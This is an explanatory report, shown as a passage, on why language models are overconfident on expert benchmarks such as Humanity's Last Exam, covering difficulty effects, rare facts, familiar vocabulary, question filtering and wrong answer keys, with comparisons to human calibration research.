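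The difficulty of expert questions can't fully explain the confidence gap, because models with similar accuracy on the same questions can have very different calibration errors. In Scale AI's figures from August 2025, six entries had accuracies between 17.8% and 21.6%, close enough that chance could explain much of the spread, but their calibration errors ranged from 34 to 72. The entry with an error of 34 can't have averaged more than about 54% confidence, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, with nearly the same accuracy, was almost always close to certain. In May 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro were also close in accuracy, at 44.3% and 46.4%, but their errors were 38 and 51.

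In November 2026, Scale AI's leaderboard still listed the February figures for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Pro, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had 46.4% accuracy and a calibration error of 51. The second-placed entry was the most striking, with an error of 20 at 46.5% accuracy. Its overconfidence averaged at most 20 points, less than half of what it would have been if the model had always been certain. That error is still large for anyone acting on a single answer, but it is much smaller than in the first results.

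A model's RMS error can exceed that of constant certainty. In the invented example of 100 answers, the inflated scores had an RMS error of 44 at 76% accuracy, against 24 for constant certainty. A missing confidence score counts as 100%, so a model that often omits the score will move towards constant certainty because of that rule alone. The leaderboard doesn't report AUROC, so it doesn't show how well any of these models' confidence distinguishes their mistakes from their correct answers.

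Later accuracies may also be somewhat inflated. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* lists models released after HLE separately because their developers had access to the questions. If a model learned some answers from the test, its accuracy would rise and its calibration error would probably fall, without any change in how it handles unseen questions. Mistakes in the answer key have the opposite effect, since a confident right answer marked wrong counts as overconfidence. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) attributes failures on 86 of 202 physics questions to errors in the benchmark.

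The organizers have since revised the exam. HLE-Rolling, last updated on 17 September 2026, corrects questions in response to feedback and replaces some easy ones with harder ones. HLE-Diamond, a refined subset of 1,000 questions, followed on 22 September. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, a guide to the methods of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, describes Diamond as half reasoning and half knowledge. In October, the three highest accuracies Scale Labs listed for Diamond were 60.6%, 55.0% and 53.2%, the last from Gemini 4 Argon. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 80.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra 72.2%.

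These Diamond scores are reported without calibration errors. Comparing calibration errors between the two halves could show whether models are more overconfident about facts they recall or about answers they work out, but the comparison would need careful interpretation. At 80% accuracy, a model that was always certain would have a calibration error of only 20, the same as the second-placed November entry had on the full exam with much lower confidence.

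### Does a high calibration error mean hallucination?

A hallucination is a false statement that a model makes up and presents as fact. On the HLE leaderboard, Scale AI describes the first results, with errors above 80% and accuracy below 10%, as "strong evidence for confabulation/hallucination". Researchers who study hallucination have objected that calibration error measures something else, namely how well a model estimates its chance of being right after it has answered. They support this with two extreme cases:

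- A model that always makes up a wrong answer and always states 0% confidence hallucinates every time, but its calibration error is 0.
- A model that always answers correctly and always states 0% confidence never hallucinates, but its calibration error is 100%.

Both cases are sound, and the one with zero error matters in practice. A model with low calibration error may still make things up, and a low-confidence warning won't protect a user who ignores it. For many purposes the model should withhold the answer instead, but HLE's main score gives "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer.

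The example of the underconfident model that is always right is less relevant to the first HLE results, because those models gave very few right answers. By the inequality above, a model with an error of at least 80% and accuracy of at most 10% must have a mean confidence of at least 0.64 − 0.10, or 54%. Since at least nine in ten of its answers were wrong, it must have given many wrong answers with high confidence. It is less clear whether to call all of these hallucinations, since two-fifths of the questions are mathematical and a slip in a long calculation is different from an invented fact.

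Inferring overconfidence from accuracy and calibration error becomes less reliable as accuracy rises. A model that got 45.9% right and always stated 0% confidence would have an error of about 46, not far from Gemini 3.1 Pro's 50. There is little reason to think Gemini 3.1 Pro behaves this way, since chat models often state high confidence elsewhere, but its accuracy and error alone no longer rule it out. Telling overconfidence from underconfidence at that accuracy requires the mean confidence or a reliability diagram.

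### Forecasts on open problems

The people who wrote HLE's questions know the answers. Research often involves questions nobody has answered, where a confidence score would help people decide what to work on. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, using questions from geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics that uses differential equations to study curved spaces.

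On 12 August 2026, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling in one or two focused sessions. Half were meant to be little known and half moderately known, which excluded the field's famous problems. It stated a probability of success for each before the main attempt. Instances of the same model then worked on all 100 until 1 September, using web search, symbolic and numerical computation, and separate instances as reviewers. The accepted solutions have proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

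The main analysis excludes thirteen problems. Eight already had solutions when the model made its forecasts, six in published work and two that the model had found while compiling the list. Three had no clear true-or-false statement. For the remaining two, the model found answers that worked only because the wording left out conditions, so they didn't solve the problems the original authors intended.

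That left 87 problems. The model's stated probabilities averaged 0.617, so if they were calibrated it would have solved about 54 of them. It solved nine, or 10.3%, which is impressive for open conjectures but about 51 points below the model's forecast. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% every time. A forecaster who knew the overall success rate in advance and stated it every time would have scored about 0.09.

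| Stated probability | Problems | Mean stated probability | Solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 2 | 4.8% |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 1 | 5.3% |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 3 | 17.6% |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 3 | 37.5% |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 | 0% |

The forecasts ranked the problems (AUROC 0.714) much better than they estimated the probability of solving them. The model solved four of the 17 problems with a forecast of at least 0.75, and five of the other 70. A mathematician with time for only 17 attempts would have done well to choose those 17 problems, though most attempts would probably still have failed.

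Khaitan and colleagues explain the overconfidence partly by noting that high forecasts often accompanied a real mathematical structure that the model could exploit, but the model often got no further than finding a promising way to simplify the problem. It reduced the one problem with a 90% forecast to a set of inequalities that it couldn't prove.

The way the problems were selected probably contributed too. The model had to find 100 problems with at least even odds, and it may have inflated its estimates to fill the list, since nearly half of the 87 are just above that minimum. The forecasts were still miscalibrated, because a calibrated forecaster is right half the time when it states 50%, however the problems were chosen. But the 51-point gap describes only forecasts of 50% or more. The model's forecasts could have been much closer on problems it would have rated at 10% or 20%.

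The ranking is also based on only nine successes. A standard approximation puts the 95% interval for the AUROC at roughly 0.52 to 0.91, from barely better than chance to excellent. Even this interval assumes the problems are independent, although the successes include two linked problems solved with one argument and three solved with another. The evidence of overconfidence is much stronger, because the 95% interval for the success rate is 5.5% to 18.5%, far below any average forecast the model could have given under the rules.

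## Why might confidence that works on general questions fail on specialist ones?

GPT-4o is highly confident on both obscure trivia and Humanity's Last Exam, possibly because its confidence barely changes with difficulty, whatever the subject. Specialist questions may pose additional problems because the training data may contain little about them, technical vocabulary may make them look familiar, or the model may have learned something false. All of these causes could contribute, but how much each does matters because, if difficulty were the only cause, hard trivia questions would test a model's calibration as well as hard medical questions do.

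### Difficulty alone

Psychologists found this problem in people long before language models existed. Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff published the classic experiments in 1977, which Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) had already summarized in *Calibration of Probabilities*. People chose between two answers and stated a probability, from 50% to 100%, that their choice was right. Across 16 experiments and parts of experiments, accuracy ranged from 43% to 92%, but mean confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. People were less confident on harder tests, but their confidence changed less than their accuracy, so they were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. This is called the hard-easy effect. The calibration curves hardly changed when one group took only the hard questions and another only the easy ones, so the effect didn't depend on mixing the two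 in one test.

*Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) showed how random error could contribute to miscalibration. Suppose a person's private estimates are perfectly calibrated, at 60% for half the questions and 80% for the other half, but the number they state is 20 points too high a quarter of the time and 20 points too low another quarter. The answers stated at 100% then all come from the 80% group, so only 80% of them are right, while those stated at 40% all come from the 60% group, so 60% are right. The person looks overconfident at the top of the scale and underconfident at the bottom, even though mean confidence and accuracy are both 70%.

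When judgments are grouped by true probability, stated numbers are on average too high near 0% and too low near 100%, because errors near the ends of the scale have more room in one direction than the other. For example, an error can lower a private estimate of 5% by at most 5 points but can raise it by much more. Confidence therefore varies less than accuracy does. If accuracy drops by 40 points between two tests and confidence drops by only 20, someone who was perfectly calibrated on the easier test is overconfident by 20 points on the harder one.

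Michael and colleagues looked for the hard-easy effect in eleven language models, using six sets of questions. They preregistered the study, committing to their main analyses in advance. Overall, the models stated 88% confidence in their answers and got 79% right. All but the smallest model were underconfident on SciQ's school-level science questions and on reading questions from the SAT, a US college admissions test. Most models got more than 90% of each set right. On logic puzzles from the LSAT, the US law school admissions test, average accuracy was 58.6% and the models were overconfident on average.

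That LSAT average combines two distinct groups of models. Four models got more than 95% of the 86 puzzles right. Three of them had mean confidence within 5 points of their accuracy, and OpenAI's o3 was underconfident by 15 points. The other seven got between 29% and 45% right and were overconfident by 26 to 55 points. All eleven models were given the same puzzles, which require no knowledge of law, so the subject can't explain the split. The split also shows that how hard a question is depends on the model answering it.

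### A test with known probabilities

Michael and colleagues also built a test, LifeEval, which varies difficulty while keeping the subject fixed. The prompt gives an American's sex and an age they have already reached. The model predicts their age at death and gives a probability that the prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The real probability comes from US life tables. The models' average stated probability was 34.2% for the one-year margin, where the real probability was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the twenty-year margin, where the real probability was 92.0%.

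A straight line through these two points, with both quantities in percent, is

$$\text{confidence} \approx 28.8 + 0.56 \times \text{accuracy}.$$

Along this line, confidence falls by only 5.6 points for every 10-point fall in accuracy. Confidence equals accuracy at about 66%. A model that followed the line would give these results on four tests:

| Accuracy on the test | Mean confidence | Overconfidence (points) |
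|---|---|---|
| 95% | 82% | −13 |
| 66% | 66% | 0 |
| 35% | 48% | 13 |
| 5% | 32% | 27 |

This model would seem underconfident if tested only on an easy benchmark and badly overconfident if tested only on a very hard one, but both results would come from the same response to difficulty.

The line averages over very different models, though. For each model, Michael and colleagues estimated how much overconfidence grows with difficulty, on a scale where 0 means that confidence adjusts fully to difficulty and 1 means that it doesn't adjust at all. The average was 0.17 for the five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and 0.73 for the six chat models. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996, so the width of the margin made almost no difference to its confidence. Some of the reasoning models may have done well because they had memorized the life tables. More than 70%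 of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro contained strong signs of memorization. But Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.18 with almost no such signs.

LifeEval also makes its difficulty obvious, since a one-year margin is harder to hit than a twenty-year one. The difficulty of exam questions is seldom so clear. Sonnet 3.7 responded well to LifeEval's margins but was overconfident by 39 points on the LSAT puzzles. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of a graduate economics exam, found a similar problem with expert material. The models could identify the very hardest tasks, but their difficulty ratings for the rest barely tracked their success.

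Difficulty doesn't fully explain miscalibration, even on general questions. The eleven models averaged 82% accuracy on BoolQ's true-or-false trivia, where the LifeEval line predicts underconfidence of about 7 points, but they were overconfident by about 10. The line also implies about 30% confidence for GPT-4o on Humanity's Last Exam, while the model's accuracy and calibration error imply at least 77%. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) found that people who got 66% of a set of yes-or-no questions right were far less overconfident than models with similar accuracy. The fact that confidence changes too little with difficulty therefore helps more in predicting where overconfidence will appear than how large it will be.

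### Facts too rare to learn

A model can work out a sum it has never seen, but it can't work out an arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's birthday, because no pattern predicts it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) build a statistical argument on such facts in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Specialist fields contain many facts that are close to arbitrary, such as the catalogue number of a manuscript or the date of a minor court ruling.

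If the training data contain 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 are about people whose birthday appears only once, many other people's birthdays probably don't appear at all. An estimate that goes back to Alan Turing uses the share of statements that appear exactly once, here 20%, to approximate the chance that the next person drawn will be new. If users ask about people as often as the training text mentions them, about one question in five will concern a birthday the model has never seen, and any date it gives will almost certainly be wrong.

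It is easy to misread this as a claim that models forget whatever they have seen only once. In the argument, the single appearances serve as a gauge of how much is missing altogether. The formal version says that, with at least 99% probability,

$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{W} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta.$$

Here $s$ is the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer, $W$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and $N$ is the number of training examples. With 364 wrong dates, 100 million examples and $s$ at 20%, the two middle terms together subtract about 2 percentage points, so the error rate is at least 18% minus δ.

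The last term, δ, measures miscalibration in a much weaker sense than ECE does. It compares how much probability the model and the training text place on answers above a single cut-off. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but δ would be large because its answers would no longer match the training text.

The theorem predicts wrong answers on rare facts, but those answers need not be overconfident. A model that had never seen a person's birthday in training could give each date a probability of 1 in 365. Rare facts lead to overconfidence only if the model also fails to lower its confidence on facts it hasn't learned, and calibration across the whole training distribution does little to rule that out.

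Suppose specialist questions make up 1% of the distribution and a model is overconfident on them by 60 points. This adds only 0.6 points to its overall overconfidence, which a similarly slight underconfidence on everything else would cancel. Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary training keeps δ small because otherwise a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would improve its predictions. By the same reasoning, training does less to correct the specialist 1%, because rescaling those probabilities alone would improve the model's predictions much less. Test averages can also hide the problem. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) compared six topics using the same question template and warns that easy topics, such as rivers, would dominate a pooled score and hide poor calibration on harder ones, such as awards.

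There is fairly direct evidence that training-data coverage affects accuracy. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) tested models and five French speakers on French quiz questions. On the six topics where the models did worst, people's scores fell gradually from beginner to expert questions, while the models stayed close to chance at every level. Because these topics were chosen for the models' low scores, the low average is expected, but the models' failure to do better on easier questions is informative. If the training data hardly mention a topic, a beginner question may be as hard for a model as an expert one.

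The effect on confidence is less consistent. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on rare facts, concludes that confidence doesn't fall in proportion as facts become rarer and errors more common. But the result can depend on how researchers measure confidence. *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (2024) asked models to name celebrities' parents and, in a harder version, to name the famous child of a given parent. One OpenAI model's accuracy fell from 55% to 15% on the harder version. Its token probabilities reflected the rarity of the facts much better than its stated confidence did. The share of questions on which it was confident and wrong fell from 28% to 6% when measured by token probabilities, but rose from 22% to 26% when measured by stated confidence.

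### Familiar words without the knowledge

A question about an obscure drug interaction may consist entirely of words that appear thousands of times in a model's training data. If familiar wording raises the model's confidence, that confidence will be too high when the model lacks the knowledge to answer.

Models have internal signals of familiarity. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) found features inside Google's Gemma 2 that respond to familiar names and others that respond to unfamiliar ones. The Galapagos Islands activate the first kind, and the Glibberthorn, an invented plant, activates the second. Models can also misjudge familiarity. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognize a specific person behind 14% to 20% of made-up names.

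The best evidence that familiarity affects confidence in wrong answers comes from questions about films and songs. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked six models who directed a film or performed a song, and asked some of them where a basketball player was born. They measured association by counting the Wikipedia articles that mention both the subject of the question and the model's answer. A strongly associated wrong answer might be a film's producer when the question asks for its director. Among ChatGPT's wrong answers, those with a stronger association tended to have higher token probabilities, with partial correlations of 0.50 for films and 0.66 for songs. Going from 7 to 32 billion parameters within one model family didn't remove the effect. It nearly disappeared for basketball questions, where players and their birthplaces seldom appear in the same article.

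The evidence from specialist vocabulary is thinner. *On the Use of LLMs for Specialised Terminology* (2026) asked four models for the equivalents of technical terms in two fields. Their confidence stayed high even when they missed the right term, and all four got their best results in natural language processing but were more confident in the other field tested. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a general Llama model with a version adapted to medicine on two tasks involving medical jargon. The medical version was less accurate and more overconfident. The extra training may have made the vocabulary familiar without adding the knowledge these tasks needed, or it may have damaged calibration in some unrelated way.

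A model's confidence also depends on the level of expertise it is told to assume. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, told three models to answer as an expert or as a layman. The expert role raised their confidence and the layman role lowered it, but accuracy stayed similar. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise found that confidence depended more on how a model phrased its reasoning than on whether the reasoning was right.

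These studies don't isolate vocabulary as a cause. One way to do so, which none of them included, is to ask each question in both technical and plain language and check whether the technical wording raises confidence but not accuracy.

### Mistakes the model has learned

A mistake learned in training is harder to detect than a guess, because repeated samples will tend to agree on it. If a model was trained on many old textbooks that recommend a treatment doctors have since abandoned, it may recommend that treatment every time, with high token probability and high stated confidence.

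Kalai and colleagues note that base models can reproduce errors in their training data, and that post-training removes some common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Specialist errors may survive post-training more often, because the people who rate answers would need training in the field to recognize them. This guess is plausible, but Kalai and colleagues don't test it.

There is reasonably good evidence that models' confidence is less reliable on questions about popular misconceptions. In tests by Tian and colleagues, GPT-4's stated confidence was far worse calibrated on TruthfulQA than on ordinary trivia. Lichtenstein and colleagues warn of a similar problem in studies of people, where perfect calibration is impossible on "deceptive" questions, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. A benchmark that keeps only questions that models fail could collect many such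 questions, making learned mistakes look more common than they are in ordinary use.

ChatGPT's answers to the basketball questions hint at systematic error beyond popular myths. Only 13% of its wrong answers were distinct, compared with about 80% for films and songs, and the wrong cities were usually better known than the right ones. It seems to have defaulted to a few famous places. However, many players come from the same cities, so some repetition is expected. The experiment also took only one answer per question, so it can't show whether the model would have repeated each mistake.

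Of the four explanations, specialist misconceptions has the weakest evidence. A study could collect questions on which a model gives the same wrong answer across repeated samples, then ask specialists whether that answer matches a known error in their field. This would also help distinguish a learned mistake from a default guess.

### General and specialist questions at equal accuracy

To separate the effect of specialist content from that of difficulty, we can compare a model's confidence on general and specialist questions that have the same format and that it gets right equally often. If difficulty alone explains the overconfidence, it should be equal on both sets. Extra overconfidence on the specialist questions would point to sparse coverage, familiar vocabulary or learned mistakes. The questions have to be matched separately for each model, because the LSAT puzzles that were too hard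 for GPT-4o were easy for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Lichtenstein and colleagues describe a test in which psychology graduate students answered 50 questions about psychology and 50 about general knowledge. The students got 76% of each set right. The researchers thought that experts might have a better sense of where their knowledge ends, even at equal accuracy, but they found no difference in calibration between the two sets.

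No published study of language models appears to have been designed to run this test. *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) comes fairly close. It tested five models on TruthfulQA, MMLU and MedMCQA (medical entrance exam questions), which it treated as increasingly specialized. Calibration, by its main measure, did not systematically decline as the questions became more specialized. But the three sets weren't matched for accuracy, and the comparison used the best confidence method for each model on each set, which could hide methods that fail on medical questions.

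*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) measured discrimination (how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones), not calibration, in 33 models on 1,500 MMLU questions. Of six subject groups, applied and professional subjects had the lowest average accuracy, 82.8%, but the highest average AUROC, 0.750. Formal reasoning had the lowest AUROC, 0.655. Evidently, professional subject matter doesn't necessarily make confidence less informative, at least on an exam where most answers are right. Differences in accuracy didn't explain the AUROC ranking in any simple way, but Cacioli didn't match accuracy across the groups.

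Xu and colleagues' published results allow a rough version of the test, although they didn't make the comparison themselves. They gave three models four-option questions at high-school and college level from MMLU, and at expert level from GPQA. Biology was the easiest expert subject, and each model had nearly the same accuracy on it as on one of the lower-level physics sets. The figures below are percentages and use ordinary verbalized confidence.

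| Model | Lower-level set | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy, expert biology | ECE, expert biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | High-school physics | 48.7 | 40.9 | 47.1 | 39.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | College physics | 53.0 | 32.8 | 54.3 | 29.9 |
| GPT-4o | College physics | 67.0 | 25.3 | 68.6 | 20.1 |

Calibration wasn't worse on the expert questions in any of the three pairs. On expert physics, GPT-4o's accuracy was only 43.3% and its expected calibration error was 43.4%, more than twice its calibration error on expert biology. Calibration here seems to depend more on accuracy than on the level of training a question requires.

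This is weak evidence, though. The biology results are consistent with a set of only 70 questions, in which case chance alone could shift each accuracy by ten points or more. The pairs also compare physics with biology, and all three models date from 2024. Accuracy and ECE could match even if discrimination were lost, as on MedXpertQA, where confidence largely stops separating right answers from wrong ones.

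## How much of the gap comes from how expert questions are chosen and marked?

Expert benchmarks are hard partly because their makers throw away questions that models answer correctly. This filtering keeps a test useful for longer, but because it leaves the questions that models got wrong, even a perfectly calibrated model can look badly overconfident on them.

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) filtered submitted questions by testing them on language models before anyone reviewed them. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus two more OpenAI models if the question had no image. A question that required an exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still pass if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. Phan and colleagues counted more than 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 passed. Expert reviewers and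 the organizers cut these to 2,700 public questions, and later corrections reduced the number to 2,500.

### A calibrated model on filtered questions

Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to its answers on 1,000 questions and gets 900 of them right, so it is calibrated. A second model acts as the filter. It fails on 5% of the questions the first model gets right, which is 45 questions, and on 60% of those the first model gets wrong, which is 60. The benchmark keeps these 105 questions. On them, the first model is right

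$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.05}{0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.60} = \frac{0.045}{0.105} \approx 43\%$$

of the time. It still states 90% confidence, so it now looks overconfident by 47 points, although nothing about the model has changed.

The size of the effect depends on how closely the two models' errors agree. In the example, the filter model is wrong 12 times as often on questions the first model gets wrong as on questions the first model gets right. Filtering divides the first model's odds of being right by that ratio, which lowers them from 9:1 to 0.75:1.

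| Filter's failure rate when the first model is wrong, relative to when it is right | Accuracy of answers given 90% confidence | Accuracy of answers given 50% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Equal (errors unrelated) | 90% | 50% |
| 3 times as high | 75% | 25% |
| 12 times as high | 43% | 8% |
| 50 times as high | 15% | 2% |

Several filters can lower accuracy more than one can. If a second filter also had a ratio of 12, and its failures were otherwise unrelated to those of the first, the combined ratio would be 144 and accuracy at 90% confidence would fall to about 6%. Models share many of their mistakes, so a second filter usually lowers accuracy by less than this.

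The effect is most extreme when a model is tested on questions that were selected because it got them wrong. If the model always gave the same answer to the same question, it would get every exact-answer question wrong, however well calibrated it was elsewhere. GPT-4o was close to this case on HLE. It got a few questions right mainly because text generation is partly random and because guesses on multiple-choice questions sometimes succeed.

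The effect should weaken for later models. A much stronger model can answer many questions that the models of 2024 got wrong, so its errors should overlap less with theirs. If the ratio fell from 12 to 3, answers with 90% confidence would be right 75% of the time instead of 43%. But some of the effect will remain if new models repeat old mistakes because their training data is similar, and it returns whenever the organizers replace easy questions with ones that newer models get wrong.

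The early HLE results don't show how much the filter mattered. The four main filter models had calibration errors of 83% to 89%, but Grok 2, which wasn't used to filter questions, did no better, with a calibration error of 87% and 3.0% accuracy. It may have made much the same mistakes as the filter models, or the questions may have been far too hard for it.

A rough calculation suggests that filtering alone can't explain GPT-4o's result. GPT-4o was wrong on nearly all of the 13,000 questions that passed. If its confidence on them resembled its confidence on the final exam, that confidence averaged between 77% and 92%. At 85%, a calibrated model makes 15 mistakes per 100 answers, so it would have to answer about 87,000 questions to make 13,000 mistakes, and the whole pool had little more than 70,000. At 77%, it would have to answer about 57,000. The pool was large enough for that, but GPT-4o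 must also have failed many questions, on top of those 13,000, that were filtered out because o1 or another model answered them correctly. GPT-4o was therefore probably overconfident on the submitted questions too.

Contributors competed for $500,000 in prizes by writing questions that models would fail, so they had good reason to look for questions likely to mislead them. Phan and colleagues also looked for questions that models answered correctly with web search but not without it, and removed those that were easy to find online. That makes sense for a test of knowledge and reasoning, but it also removes some well-documented facts that a professional might reasonably ask about.

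### The same dispute in psychology

Psychologists argued about question selection decades earlier. In *Probabilistic Mental Models*, Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) proposed that people who can't recall an answer rely on cues whose reliability they have learned from experience. Asked which of two West German cities is larger, a person might choose the one with a football team in the top division. This cue was right for 91% of the pairs in which only one city had such a team. Someone who uses it and states 91% confidence will be calibrated if those pairs are chosen at random, but overconfident if the quizmaster favors pairs in which the smaller city has the team.

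General-knowledge tests often favour questions with surprising answers. They are more likely to include a question about whether New York or Rome is farther north (Rome is) than one comparing Berlin with Rome. Gigerenzer and colleagues compare this to a wine taster whose friend sometimes picks an atypical bottle to test him. The taster may know wine well but will still be wrong more often than his confidence in each guess implies.

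They tested the idea on 80 students at the University of Konstanz. The students answered 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study and 300 questions comparing the populations of randomly drawn cities. On the general-knowledge questions, their confidence averaged 66.7% and 52.9% of their answers were right. On the city questions, their confidence averaged 70.8% and 71.7% of their answers were right, so the overconfidence disappeared. A second experiment with 97 other students gave similar results, with overconfidence of about 14 to 16 points on the selected questions and 2 to 4 on the random ones.

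Gigerenzer and colleagues then picked 50 of the city questions to match the difficulty of the general-knowledge set, and the overconfidence returned. They took this as evidence that the subject matter wasn't the cause. Choosing questions that people had often answered wrongly was enough to make calibrated judgments look overconfident, and a model filter selects questions in a similar way.

But when the students estimated afterwards how many of the 50 general-knowledge questions they had got right, they were off by only about one on average. They seem to have known that such tests are tricky without lowering their confidence in each answer. A model might likewise predict a low score on HLE while remaining confident in each answer, but HLE's prompt elicits confidence only for individual answers.

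The main objection was that the city questions were easier. Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky argued in 1992 that the hard-easy effect could explain the whole difference. They found overconfidence on difficult questions about American states, even though they hadn't chosen the questions to be misleading. Gideon Keren, another critic, wrote in 1997 that enough studies with random sampling had found overconfidence to show that it was real.

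*Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) reviewed 130 groups of participants who had answered two-option general-knowledge questions. Of these, 95 groups answered selected questions, and 35 answered questions about items drawn at random from a defined set, such as all the countries in the world. Mean confidence was 73% for both kinds of question, but accuracy was 64% on the selected questions and 72% on the random ones, so overconfidence was 9 points and 1 point respectively.

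When the harder sets were matched at 65% accuracy, overconfidence was 10 points on the selected questions and 5 on the random ones. Selection therefore mattered even at equal difficulty, but some overconfidence remained on hard questions chosen at random. Juslin and colleagues argue that much of the remaining effect is statistical. For example, overconfidence is calculated from accuracy, so a group that does badly by chance will automatically look more overconfident. After they corrected for this and for random error near the ends of the confidence scale, the hard-easy effect in their own data was no longer statistically significant. They warn that combining corrections in this way can also compound errors.

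The selection effect has held up better in the debate than the claim that people are calibrated whenever questions are sampled fairly. The evidence is limited because Juslin and colleagues advocated the sampling explanation and the matched comparison used only 12 random samples. The 5-point difference is also a poor guide to the size of the effect on HLE, because a psychologist who picks interesting questions filters them much less strictly than a program that rejects every exact-answer question a model gets right.

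### Wrong answers in the key

Filtering also increases the share of questions with wrong official answers. If the official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, and the question passes the filter. Suppose 3% of HLE's 70,000 submission attempts had wrong official answers and all of these passed. That would be 2,100 questions, or 16% of the 13,000 that went on to reviewers. A small error rate among submissions can therefore become a large one in the benchmark unless reviewers catch the mistakes. HLE's reviewers didn't have to check a full solution if doing so would take more than about five minutes.

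Wrong answer keys can make a calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose the model answers 100 questions with 80% confidence and gets 80 right. If 15 of the keys are wrong, spread evenly over the questions, and none of the model's wrong answers match them, 12 of its right answers will be marked wrong. Its measured accuracy falls to 68%, so it looks overconfident by 12 points. Under these conditions, the added overconfidence equals the model's true accuracy times the share of wrong keys, so key errors affect strong models more than weak ones.

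In July 2025, the research organization FutureHouse estimated that around 30% of HLE's text-only chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis and compared the answers with published literature. It also released a smaller set of questions it had checked.

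Phan and colleagues had already paid people to report errors and removed those they confirmed. They estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers in the whole public exam, and a further review of biology, chemistry and health questions put the rate at about 18%. The 18% figure required agreement among several reviewers. Counting every question that at least one reviewer disputed raised it to 25%, close to FutureHouse's estimate. Phan and colleagues argue that a single reviewer can miss a decades-old paper that confirms an answer, and that some answers come from contributors' laboratory experience, which a literature search may not confirm. Part of the dispute is therefore about what counts as an error, but even the lower figures are high enough to distort the measured calibration of a strong model.

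The most detailed correction so far is Alibaba's *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which accepted 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged, revised 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect scores, but others changed the answer. In one medical question, the answer key attributed a complete oculomotor palsy, a paralysis of the nerve that controls most eye movements, to damage in the reticular formation. The corrected answer is the midbrain.

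Zhai and colleagues then tested models on the original and corrected versions of the text-only questions. The last two columns cover only questions whose wording or answer changed.

| Model | Accuracy gain, full set (points) | Calibration error, full set | Accuracy gain, revised questions (points) | Calibration error, revised questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10.0 | 45 → 36 | 38.0 | 63 → 28 |
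| Gemini 3 Pro | 7.8 | 56 → 49 | 29.9 | 74 → 45 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.9 | 40 → 32 | 30.1 | 59 → 27 |
| Grok 4.1 | 9.1 | 73 → 63 | 34.8 | 83 → 47 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 11.5 | 56 → 46 | 39.6 | 70 → 28 |

On the full set, calibration error fell by about one point for every point of accuracy gained, while average confidence barely changed. The corrections lowered the models' calibration errors by an eighth to a fifth. Wrong answer keys and faulty wording therefore accounted for a substantial part of the gap for these models, but most of it remained.

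Even this estimate may be too high or too low. Frontier models helped to check and repair the questions, although human experts made the final decisions. If those experts leaned towards the models' answers, the corrections would make the models look more accurate and better calibrated than they are. DeepSeek-V3.2 got 47% of the revised questions right but only 36% of the full corrected set, which could reflect this bias. The revised questions could also be easier, because an easy question could pass the filter only if its answer key was wrong. The 689 uncertain questions may contain more mistakes, which would bias the estimate in the other direction.

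Wrong answer keys can't explain the overconfidence in the first HLE results. Even if 30% of the keys were wrong and GPT-4o had answered all of those questions correctly, its true accuracy would have been about 33%. Its average confidence was at least 77%, so it would still have been overconfident by at least 44 percentage points.

### Lucky guesses and familiar questions

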